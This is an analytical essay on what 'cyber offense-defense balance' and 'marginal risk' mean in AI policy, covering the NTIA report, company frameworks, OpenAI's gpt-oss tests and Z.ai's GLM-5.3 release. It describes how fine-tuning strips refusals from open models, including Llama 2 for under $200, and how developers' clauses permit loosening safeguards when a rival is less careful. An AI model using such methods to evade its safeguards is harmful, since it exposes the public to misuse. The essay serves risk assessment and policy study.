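# What AI policy arguments mean by the cyber offense-defense balance

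## What a claim about the cyber offense-defense balance has to specify

The offense-defense balance in cybersecurity is the relative advantage of those who attack computer systems and those who protect them. It comes up in most arguments about AI and hacking, including whether developers should publish the parameters of their models, who should get early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, and what tests a law should require before release. People disagree about which way the balance leans, and Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, has published work on both sides. Research it published on internet-wide metrics suggests that defenders may at last be gaining, especially in software security. *Beyond Model Restrictions*, also from Aspen Digital, is much more pessimistic, partly because of data from a dashboard called the Zero Day Clock. The dashboard puts the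 mean time between the public disclosure of a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) and its exploitation in real attacks at under one day.

Both could be right. The gap exists only for flaws that somebody exploited, so it doesn't show how many flaws there are or how many attacks fail. Software could contain fewer exploitable flaws every year while attackers exploit the remaining ones faster. Whether that combination "favors defense" depends on what one measures.

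### From the security dilemma to a cost ratio

The term comes from international relations. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, used it in 1978 to explain how states that want only to be safe can end up at war. In what scholars call the security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its neighbor can't be sure of that aim and arms too, and both end up less safe. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. He called a world in which attack has the advantage and the two look alike "doubly dangerous". He used the balance to help explain how likely war is, not to forecast losses from attacks such as ransomware.

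Even in that theory, a greater offensive advantage does not always make the outcome worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. It finds that their welfare is highest when defense has a strong advantage, falls to its lowest point somewhere in the middle, and then rises again as offensive advantage grows further.

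Critics of the theory complained that nobody agreed on a definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered with a ratio:

balance = (cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory) ÷ (cost of the forces the defender has deployed)

A high value means that defense has the advantage. By an old military rule of thumb, an invader needs three times the defender's force, so if a soldier costs the same on both sides, the ratio is 3. The numerator is what an attacker would have to spend to win, regardless of what attackers actually spend.

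Territory has no obvious counterpart on a computer network. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in security, keeps the idea of cost but omits territory, defining the balance as the comparative investment each side needs for victory. A claim that uses this definition has to specify what counts as victory, because copying an email archive and wrecking a centrifuge are different goals that require very different investments.

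Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) generalize the idea in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* with a contest success function, which gives the expected outcome of an attack for any level of investment by the attacker and the defender. The balance is the relative effectiveness of the two investments, and it can change as both grow. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software vulnerabilities, rising investment favors offense when spending is low and defense once it is high enough. Two people who share a definition could therefore disagree because one is thinking of today's budgets and the other of budgets ten times as large.

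Another approach is to count value as well as cost. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argued that any measurement has to include what an operation is worth to each side. Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost. Her test case is Stuxnet, the malicious software the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, because they had to learn how Iranian engineers controlled centrifuge pressure, and such knowledge is mostly not stored on computers. It set the nuclear program back by less than three months. On cost alone, defense had the advantage. But both sides valued the program at far more than they spent, so the attack could still look worthwhile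 to the attacker. Slayton therefore warns operators of industrial systems that the high cost of an attack does not protect them from someone willing to pay it.

### The meanings in Lohn's review

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, went through this literature with AI in mind. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense, nine that it favors defense, and 48 further propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Jervis himself had assembled. For each he considered what various degrees of AI progress might do, and he describes the results as preliminary. On the way he found that writers use the one phrase for several outcomes:

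- Stability, which is Jervis's sense. If a technology helps defenders more, rivals have less reason to strike.
- Money. Some analysts take it as a sign of offensive advantage that defenders outspend attackers. Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude, and actual spending is in any case a different thing from the required spending in Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio.
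- Extent of damage. Financial losses have been substantial, while military effects have been more muted; Russia leaned mainly on conventional weapons in Ukraine.
- Vulnerability or coercion. A small state can threaten the many digital targets of a richer one. Its influence may grow even while the risk of a serious attack falls, if cyber operations let off pressure that would otherwise build.
- Difficulty, inconvenience or efficiency. Lohn's example is the frustration of remembering thirty passwords and working on machines cut off from any network. People bear that cost even in a year without a breach.

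Lohn concludes that a single definition is probably not feasible and perhaps not desirable. The reason, according to the summary on the website of CSET, the Georgetown research center where he works, is that attackers and defenders have too many different goals, and too many ways to reach them, for there to be one answer to whether AI will make offense or defense dominant. He would rather ask how AI will shift the current balance and how policy can push it toward defense.

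To know whether a policy pushes toward defense, one still has to specify which of these outcomes to measure. A rule that forces staff to use longer passwords and disconnected machines may reduce damage but will increase inconvenience. Both outcomes are on Lohn's list, so the rule could push toward defense on the first while pushing toward offense on the second.

### Five choices that turn the phrase into a measure

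An operationalization defines a concept precisely enough to measure it. For the cyber balance, it has to specify the quantity, the baseline, the actors, the period and the statistic.

The quantity measured can be money, time, the success rate of attacks, the number of usable flaws, or losses. Lawfare published a framework from a Columbia University project that sorts indicators into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The three don't necessarily move together. For example, the number of attackers can grow while software gets harder to break, and losses may rise or fall as a result.

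A claim about the balance needs a baseline, the situation it compares against. The simplest mistake is to confuse who has the advantage now with how the advantage is changing. Jun (2024), in *How Will AI Change Cyber Operations?*, quotes the chief technology officer of US Army Cyber Command, who said that the attacker currently has the advantage and that AI is starting to give it back to the defender. Both statements can be true. The baseline also has to specify which tools are already available, which is harder to settle. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) released in June 2026. It did about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer exercises, which puts it four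 to seven months behind the closed frontier. Such a release gives attackers a great deal compared with a world without AI, but less compared with one in which they could already rent a similar model. In the second case, they mainly gain freedom from the developer's refusals and monitoring. This second kind of comparison is called marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to a stated baseline.

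A claim also has to specify which attackers and defenders it covers. Lohn sorts attackers into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders, and defenders into groups ranging from national governments and critical infrastructure to small firms that cannot afford a security team. AI will not affect these groups equally. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on trailing-edge organizations because cheap AI labor could expose them to far more attacks than human operators had time to carry out. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, instead treat society as a whole as the affected party, reasoning that a released model reaches everybody.

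Experts' answers also depend on the period. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, more than eight in ten respondents thought AI would "very likely" improve every defensive capability they were asked about, while 57% said it was helping attackers more in the near term. These answers are compatible because defenders can gain from AI even if attackers gain more during the transition period, the time between a capability's arrival and its full adoption by both sides. Neither answer is a forecast of the long-run equilibrium, where the balance settles after that.

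Finally, a claim has to specify which statistic it uses. *Beyond Model Restrictions* compares the mean time before exploitation with the median time organizations take to fix a flaw, but a few extreme cases can change a mean a lot without changing the median. An average can also improve while tail risk, the risk from rare events with very large losses, gets worse.

Phishing shows how two of these choices can reverse the answer. Jun reported in April 2024 that people clicked on AI-written phishing emails slightly less often than on emails written by trained human deceivers, and that in an IBM study a model took five minutes to write one while the humans took 16 hours. If the quantity is clicks per email, the model gave attackers no uplift, meaning no gain in success, speed or scale. But an attacker using the model can write 192 emails in the time one used to take, so even at half the click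 rate they would get about 96 times as many clicks per hour of work. The answer also depends on the attacker. Criminals who send phishing emails indiscriminately gain a lot from the extra volume. A state-backed group that has few targets and badly wants to stay hidden gains little, and Jun suspects that such groups may use the model for little more than fixing their grammar. Models have improved since then, so the numbers are out of date, but the same differences would appear with newer models.

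### The substitution test

A reader can test whether a policy argument depends on its definition of the balance by changing the definition while holding the facts fixed. If the recommendation changes, the argument depends on that definition, and people who reject the definition have no reason to accept the recommendation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model cuts the time attackers need to turn a disclosed flaw into a working attack from 30 days to 5. A large bank uses the same model to cut its patching time from 40 days to 4. A town's water utility, with old equipment and one person in charge of IT, cuts its time from 90 days to 80. The bank's exposure per flaw falls from 10 days to none, while the utility's grows from 60 days to 75, even though it also patches faster.

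Suppose someone argues that the model shifts the balance toward defense, so its developer should release it at once. This argument fails the test because its premise is true under some definitions of the balance and false under others. If the balance means days of exposure at large firms, the premise is true and supports the recommendation. If it means days of exposure at small utilities, the premise is false on the same numbers, and the same reasoning favors holding the model back until the utilities have caught up. If it means patching time alone, the premise is true for both the large firms and the small utilities.

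Other recommendations pass this test. The proposal that software makers should run the model over their code before they ship it holds under all three definitions, because a flaw that never ships exposes neither the bank nor the utility. The proposal could still be a bad one, since the facts may be wrong or the cost too high, but an opponent has to dispute something other than the meaning of "balance".

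### Two expert assessments from 2026

Neither of the two broad expert syntheses published in 2026 offers a settled measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so policymakers can err by acting too early or by waiting. Cybersecurity is a clear case. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the document, reports that it remains uncertain whether AI will ultimately help attackers or defenders more, though offensive capability is currently rising faster. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review* highlights the related finding that criminals and state-backed groups clearly use AI, but nobody can say with confidence that this has made attacks larger or more severe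 overall, because causality is hard to prove. The baseline described above is missing because no one can observe the same year without AI.

As Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the report, restrictions on harmful cyber uses can slow defensive work, such as developing agents that find vulnerabilities before attackers do. A measure that counts only the attacks a restriction prevents would leave out this effect on defense.

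The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation for American policymakers, argues that AI will favor attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later. AI can easily compress reconnaissance, the search for vulnerabilities and the deception of staff into fewer, faster steps. Monitoring systems, checking alerts and installing patches are harder to compress, because teams have to coordinate and a careless fix can break something important. Over a longer period, defenders could run testing, patching and detection continuously, with a view of their own systems that outsiders lack. Paul England, a co-author, says the central task is to "shorten the interval between these two regimes" (quoted in Galvin, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026).

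However, the National Academies consultation acknowledges that there are no widely accepted frameworks for evaluating AI-enabled cyber capabilities, and its terms of reference mention a "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity" in general. The forecast is therefore a plausible inference by well-informed people from how attack and defense work is organized. No one could use existing metrics to measure the attackers' near-term advantage or to determine the year it ended. The consultation's comparison with the early internet suggests why good metrics are still lacking. Capability was easy to demonstrate then and security was hard to quantify, so security got less attention.

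### The objection that the theory does not fit cyberspace

Some scholars would drop the concept of an offense-defense balance. Jun calls it reductive to ask whether an AI breakthrough benefits offense or defense, and notes that others find applying the theory to cyberspace "fraught" from the start. Her main example is fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program random or altered inputs until it misbehaves, revealing a flaw. Language models could make fuzzing much cheaper. Defense gains if a developer finds the flaw before the product ships, when it is easy to fix. But if someone finds it in a product that thousands of companies have already built into their systems, patching can take months or years, which gives attackers time to exploit it. The outcome also depends on government policy, since China and the United States have different rules on whether officials disclose a flaw or keep it for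 their own use. On this view, AI will mostly change which targets are exploitable, and a single verdict on whether it favors offense or defense across all of cyberspace is of little use.

Slayton reaches a similar conclusion from theory. She argues that it makes sense to speak of a balance only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. A roundtable on her article at ISSF, a forum for security scholars, summarizes her claim as saying that some kinds of offense have an advantage against some kinds of defense. The Cato Institute's *Does Cyber Offense Have Advantage* notes that the literature was already confused about how to measure the balance, and even about its central variables, before the concept was applied to computers. Most cybersecurity scholars apparently did not notice this confusion.

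People who make policy use the idea anyway. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, many developers' safety frameworks anticipate capabilities that could break the attacker-defender balance in favor of attackers. Jun's own article opens with American officials who make opposite claims about AI's effect on offense and defense. Anyone assessing such statements has to find out what they mean, whatever they think of the concept's origins.

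The critics also disagree less with people who use the term carefully than their wording suggests. Jun wants to know which targets become vulnerable and which attackers gain, and Slayton wants the operation and the adversaries named. Both are asking for a claim to specify its quantity and actors. Their objection is strong against an unspecified claim about "cyber" but much weaker against a claim such as one about days of exposure at small utilities over the next two years.

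Some decisions still require an overall judgement because they cannot vary from one operation to the next. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, banks, utilities and ransomware gangs can all download them on the same day, so someone has to weigh gains in one place against losses in another. Corsi and colleagues accept that the same system can favor offense in one area and defense in another, but they still want a judgement about society as a whole. Making that judgement requires deciding how much weight to give each area, and no metric provides those weights.

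### Which measure each policy argument seems to need

Five policy arguments recur in the debate over AI and hacking, and each seems to rely on a different measure. The table pairs each argument with a measure, as a hypothesis to test against what advocates write. Some advocates use several measures, and some switch between them within a single argument.

| Policy argument | Measure it seems to assume | Choice that carries most weight |
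|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Extra harm compared with the models and tools already available (marginal risk) | Baseline |
| Restricted access | Time in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have (lead time) | Actors and period |
| Mandatory testing | A model's measured ability at offensive tasks, set against a level that triggers safeguards (capability threshold) | Quantity |
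| Defensive acceleration, or speeding up technologies that favor defense | Where the balance settles after full adoption (long-run equilibrium) | Period |
| Critical-infrastructure regulation | Chance of rare, very large losses (tail risk) | Statistic |

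## How marginal risk is measured for open-weight releases

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), it can't get them back. It can delete the download page, but people who already have the files can pass them on. The developer can't see what they do with the model or make them install a fix. Customers reach a closed model only through servers the developer controls, so if it catches hackers among them, it can close their accounts or tighten the safeguards.

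Open-weight releases are permanent, so attackers will keep the models already published, along with search engines and free hacking tools, whatever happens to the next model. The argument over open weights therefore centers on marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing one more model would add. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged this way, but there is much less agreement about which baseline to use.

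### Six steps and a first application

The usual starting point is a framework by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors come mostly from universities and nonprofits, though a few work at companies such as Meta and Hugging Face that publish or host open models. They borrowed the approach from threat modeling in computer security, and it has six steps:

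1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and which attackers with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk on top of the first three steps.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

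"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies can't show on their own that open models increase risk, though the paper doesn't claim they are wrong. It uses biology to illustrate how researchers can reach different conclusions about the same model. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. A researcher who skips step 2, the assessment of risk that already exists without open models, will call the model dangerous, while one who starts with that step may call it harmless.

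Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to one cyber threat, the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities automatically. The attackers range from lone hackers to states. They had automated tools long before language models, including fuzzers and Metasploit, a free framework for testing whether one can break into a system. They need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Defenders use the same tools, layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and pay outsiders to report bugs.

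On step 4, the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were reliably safer for this use. A developer can monitor a closed model, but it is hard to tell attackers from security staff, who look for flaws as part of their ordinary work. On step 5, the authors were fairly optimistic because language models had already extended the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders' better access to the systems they protect lets them make better use of automated analysis.

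They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they assessed only the search for flaws. They say that other threats, such as malware creation, need their own analysis, and complain that researchers often lump different cyber threats together. They also say that the framework isn't enough to decide on a release, since it has no way to weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with threats that nobody has thought of.

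The sixth step is the most important here. Kapoor and colleagues assume that defenders will keep better access to the best tools for finding vulnerabilities and will invest in using them. They also assume that the offense-defense balance "will not change dramatically" as models improve. Citing the paper as evidence that open models won't tip the balance toward attackers is therefore circular, because its finding depends on assuming a fairly steady balance.

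### What has happened to the two assumptions

The assumption about access has weakened but still partly holds. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated GLM-5.2 roughly level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, much as Britain's AISI did. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, so anyone with the hardware could run, unmonitored, a model roughly as capable in this area as one a leading American company had been selling four months earlier. Defenders can still get something better if they qualify. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A large bank can register easily, but volunteers who maintain free software may not have done so, in which case they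 choose among the same downloadable models as attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues also relied on a separate advantage, defenders' access to their own systems. A company can read its private source code and logs, and outsiders usually can't. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, where anyone can read the code. AI has recently found many flaws in such software. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Whether such a list helps defenders more than attackers depends on how fast maintainers can fix the flaws.

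Without an accepted measure, it is harder to say whether the balance has changed dramatically. The evidence for step 4 has certainly changed. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues could point to an absence of known cases, but by 2026 the second *International AI Safety Report* treated attackers' use of AI as established. That doesn't prove a high marginal risk for any particular open model, but the steps need to be redone before applying the 2024 assessment of "low" to 2026 models. Kapoor and colleagues said the risk would change as capabilities and defenses changed.

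### The NTIA's three conditions

The American government took up the same idea in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that an executive order had required. The report is about "dual-use foundation models", roughly, large general-purpose models with serious potential for both good and harm. NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

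1. It is different in size for models with open weights than for closed models of the same class.
2. It is greater than the risk or benefit from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those whose weights are already out.

Companies and civil society groups mostly favored this approach in their comments to the agency. Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security all endorsed some form of it. GitHub went further and argued that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

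The NTIA gave two reasons for assessing marginal risk. Doing so keeps governments from treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. And since nobody can "un-release" weights, restrictions work best on models that aren't out yet. The agency also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an equally unsafe open one.

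NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter calls the marginal risk for hacking unclear and says it probably varies with the type of attack and what the attacker could already do. The agency thought the largest near-term uplift might come in phishing and other deception. It also noted that weaker attackers had already been getting better tools for years, and that many hackers might not bother to rebuild their methods around a language model. Open models can also help defenders, since a firm can run one on its own machines to look for intrusions without sending sensitive data to an outside company.

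Because of this uncertainty, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". Instead, the government should collect and evaluate evidence, be ready to act, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

The NTIA acknowledges that this advice is hard to follow, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. Their results provide a baseline but are of rather little use for predicting what a future model will add. The agency concedes that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arise only after its release. CAISI, for example, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, about three weeks after anyone could download it. If the assessment had found something alarming, the government could have warned defenders or restricted a successor, but it could not have recalled GLM-5.2 itself.

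Monitoring open-weight models now and restricting them later if necessary protects against every dangerous model except the first. That may be acceptable if the first one does limited damage and gives a clear warning, but it is unwise if a single release could do very great harm. A developer that withholds a harmless model can still publish it later, whereas one that publishes a harmful model can't recall it. An estimate of marginal risk on the day of release doesn't include the value of keeping that choice open.

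### One release, three answers

The marginal risk measured for a new open model depends heavily on the baseline, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a moderately skilled attacker breaks into a certain kind of business network in 5% of attempts with web search alone, 30% with the best earlier open model, 33% with the best closed model, and 35% with the new open model.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Uplift |
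|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| Best earlier open model | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Best closed model | 33% | 35% | 2 points |

Suppose a developer withholds any model with an uplift above 10 points. It would withhold this model if uplift were measured against web search, but could release it under either of the other baselines. Under the substitution test, the argument for release therefore depends on the baseline, even when everyone accepts the same test results.

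If we treat the NTIA's conditions as subtractions, a risk has to exceed all three alternatives to count, so the marginal risk is the smallest figure in the table, 2 points. Oddly, if a closed developer releases a better model next month and the 33% rises to 40%, the open model's marginal risk disappears, even though attackers are no worse off than before.

The closed baseline also assumes that attackers can use the closed model. If its developer refuses most harmful requests and bans the people who make them, the 33% holds only in the laboratory. Attackers' realistic alternative is then the earlier open model, and the uplift is 5 points again. If a well-known trick gets around the refusals, the uplift returns to 2 points. Estimating the marginal risk of an open release therefore means testing another developer's safeguards as well as the open model itself. Kapoor and colleagues made this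 point when they warned against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer.

A series of releases raises a different problem. In an example that again starts from 5%, five developers release open models one after another, and each model adds 6 points over the best open model before it.

| Release | Success before | Success after | Added by this release | Added since web search alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
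| First | 5% | 11% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Second | 11% | 17% | 6 points | 12 points |
| Third | 17% | 23% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Fourth | 23% | 29% | 6 points | 24 points |
| Fifth | 29% | 35% | 6 points | 30 points |

All five releases pass the 10-point test, yet attackers now succeed in 350 of 1,000 attempts, up from 50. Measured against a fixed baseline of web search, the second release would have failed. A developer can also pass deliberately by releasing more often, for example by splitting a 12-point improvement, which would fail as one release, across two. Making the test stricter doesn't help much, because smaller steps would pass a 5-point test too. The test doesn't limit the total increase or how fast it may grow.

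The example leaves out defenders, who might patch their networks between releases and push the percentages down again. If they kept up, five releases that each added 6 points might leave attackers roughly where they started. The test would pass all five releases whether or not defenders kept up, so its results can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

### The criticism of moving baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, names the two kinds of comparison. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of company safety policies found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they mean. The paper argues that with post-AI baselines,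 each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers name their baseline and be prepared to reduce the combined risk by the time it gets too high. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, also warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase.

A policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, looks at what companies have written down. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. These policies are as they stood in October 2025, and companies revise them often, but the differences in wording are instructive:

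- Amazon's threshold for offensive cyber operations concerns material uplift beyond publicly available research or existing tools "such as internet search". Depending on whether "existing tools" includes other AI models, the uplift in the example above is 30 points or much less.
- Microsoft's comparison includes currently available open-weight models, which makes it 5 points at most.
- Meta's critical threshold applies only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". A model that raises success from 33% to 35% would almost never meet that condition, since attackers could usually have done the same with something else.

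OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them loosen their own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's clause required it to rigorously confirm the situation, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer.

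Williams and colleagues think marginal analysis is sensible in general but doubt this version of it. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, and they know much less about a rival's capabilities and safeguards. A company that wants to relax its rules also has a motive to overrate the rival's model and underrate the rival's precautions. Even with perfect information, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

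The complaint about information is weaker when the rival's model has open weights. Anyone can test such a model directly, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and its refusals hardly matter because users can train them away. The NTIA cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Developers who want to relax their own safeguards can therefore point to an open release more credibly than to any other kind of competitor. The other two conditions remain doubtful. Running a very large open model takes hardware and skill, and an attacker who lacks them may stay with a closed service until its safeguards drop.

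The brief describes two ways standards could erode. In a race to the bottom, one careless company sets the baseline and the others lower their standards to match. In the slower "boiling frog" version, each company makes a small, defensible change and nobody tracks the total effect. Williams and colleagues add that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find a closer precedent in biology, where people sometimes judge the added risk of one more laboratory working on a familiar virus to be low, but those laboratories, unlike AI developers, are strictly regulated.

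The best example for critics of marginal risk may be a legal one. A man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would be enough to make him ill. Each owner can truthfully say that the man would have fallen ill without that owner's mine, so each mine's marginal contribution is zero. Some courts hold every owner liable anyway. Similarly, if any one of several open models would be enough for an attack, each has zero marginal risk given the others, even though an attacker with none of them might have failed. Some critics put the objection in moral terms, saying that other people's recklessness rarely excuses endangering strangers.

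### The case for marginal analysis

Developers still have a reason to look at the margin. Suppose the developer of the 35% model in the example withholds it. Attackers will use the closed model if they can get past its safeguards, and the earlier open model if they can't, so withholding lowers their success rate by 2 points or 5. It doesn't reverse the 30-point increase since attackers had only web search, and measuring the decision against that pre-AI baseline would credit the developer with preventing harm it can't prevent. Withholding the model also keeps researchers from studying it and firms from running it on their own networks to look for intrusions.

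The criticism does establish that different decisions need different baselines. A developer acting alone can change only the last few points, so the right baseline for it is the models already available. A government can make one rule for all developers before the first of the five releases, and that rule affects all 30 points. The right baseline for a government is therefore the pre-AI one. If it evaluates each release only against the last, it will never consider whether to make such a rule, which is the decision that matters most. The pre-AI baseline is also right for setting defense budgets, because a hospital or water utility faces the total risk, not just the latest addition to it.

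Even for a single developer's release, comparison with existing models omits the effect on other developers. The release becomes part of the next developer's baseline, and under clauses like those of OpenAI and Anthropic it could help to justify weaker safeguards elsewhere. The total effect of a 5-point release is 5 points plus the effect of whatever it leads others to do. Nobody has a good way to estimate the second part, but it is unlikely to be zero, because at least six companies have safety policies that take competitors into account.

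### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The most detailed public application of these ideas by a developer came in August 2025, when OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Developers had usually assessed open releases by checking how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that a determined attacker would modify the model before using it. They therefore made such modifications themselves through malicious fine-tuning, their term for further training a finished model as an attacker would.

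The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger of the two models for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them but kept its general ability. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text. They trained on high-school, collegiate and unclassified challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. They also tested the model in five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps as a real intruder would.

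Because OpenAI could do little after releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI launches to what the model would add to existing technology. They compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which was below the level OpenAI calls "High" capability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High in cybersecurity or biology, even after this fine-tuning.

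The choice of comparison models biased the results in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get out of them, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. The comparison with o3 probably errs in the other direction. They used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper bound on what someone could extract from the public version by getting around its refusals. Real attackers presumably got less out of o3, so the comparison may understate what an open model of similar strength gave them.

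The assessment of gpt-oss was also less marginal for hacking than it sounds. The model card lists two questions that OpenAI asked before release. The first was whether attackers could push the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance open models in biology. The main reassurance about hacking was therefore that the model stayed below a fixed ceiling. That was reasonable in 2025, when OpenAI judged that even its best released models were well below High in cybersecurity. A fixed ceiling also has the advantage that, unlike a moving baseline, it doesn't rise when competitors release new models.

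OpenAI asked outsiders to check its method. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how the company had tested whether malicious fine-tuning could reach High, but did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. The test results cannot settle that question because they measure only capability. The merits also depend on how many attackers would use the model, what they would attack, and how much good the release would do. Wallace (2026), the conference version of the paper, nonetheless concludes that the net new harm from the release is limited. This is plausible for a model weaker than o3, but contests and simulated networks cannot establish it because they do not measure harm.

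### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

A newer case is GLM-5.3, an open model that comes close to the best closed ones. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced the model and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would get access during the delay while the company tested and strengthened its controls. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before. Z.ai then published the weights under a license that lets people do almost anything with them.

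The size of the marginal risk again depends on which models are used for comparison. According to the developer's own model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's scores on benchmarks for exploiting flaws. That is a large improvement on the company's best earlier model, but there is little or no improvement on the closed American models, since Axios describes the Chinese models as closing in on them and the card claims the top result on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities. However, the closed models that are best at exploitation are available only to registered organizations. A criminal who can't register would realistically use the earlier open models instead, so the larger improvement is the relevant one for that case.

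The delay affects when attackers get the weights but does little to change what they get. Defenders had two weeks to find and fix flaws with the model before anyone could use it unmonitored, and the value of that head start depends on lead time. The strengthened safeguards are worth less after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff later wrote with Concordia AI, notes that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods for making models refuse harmful requests. One skilled team can strip the safeguards and share the result, after which ordinary users need no special skill. The framework presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, but this is not an independent assessment because Z.ai made the release and helped write the framework.

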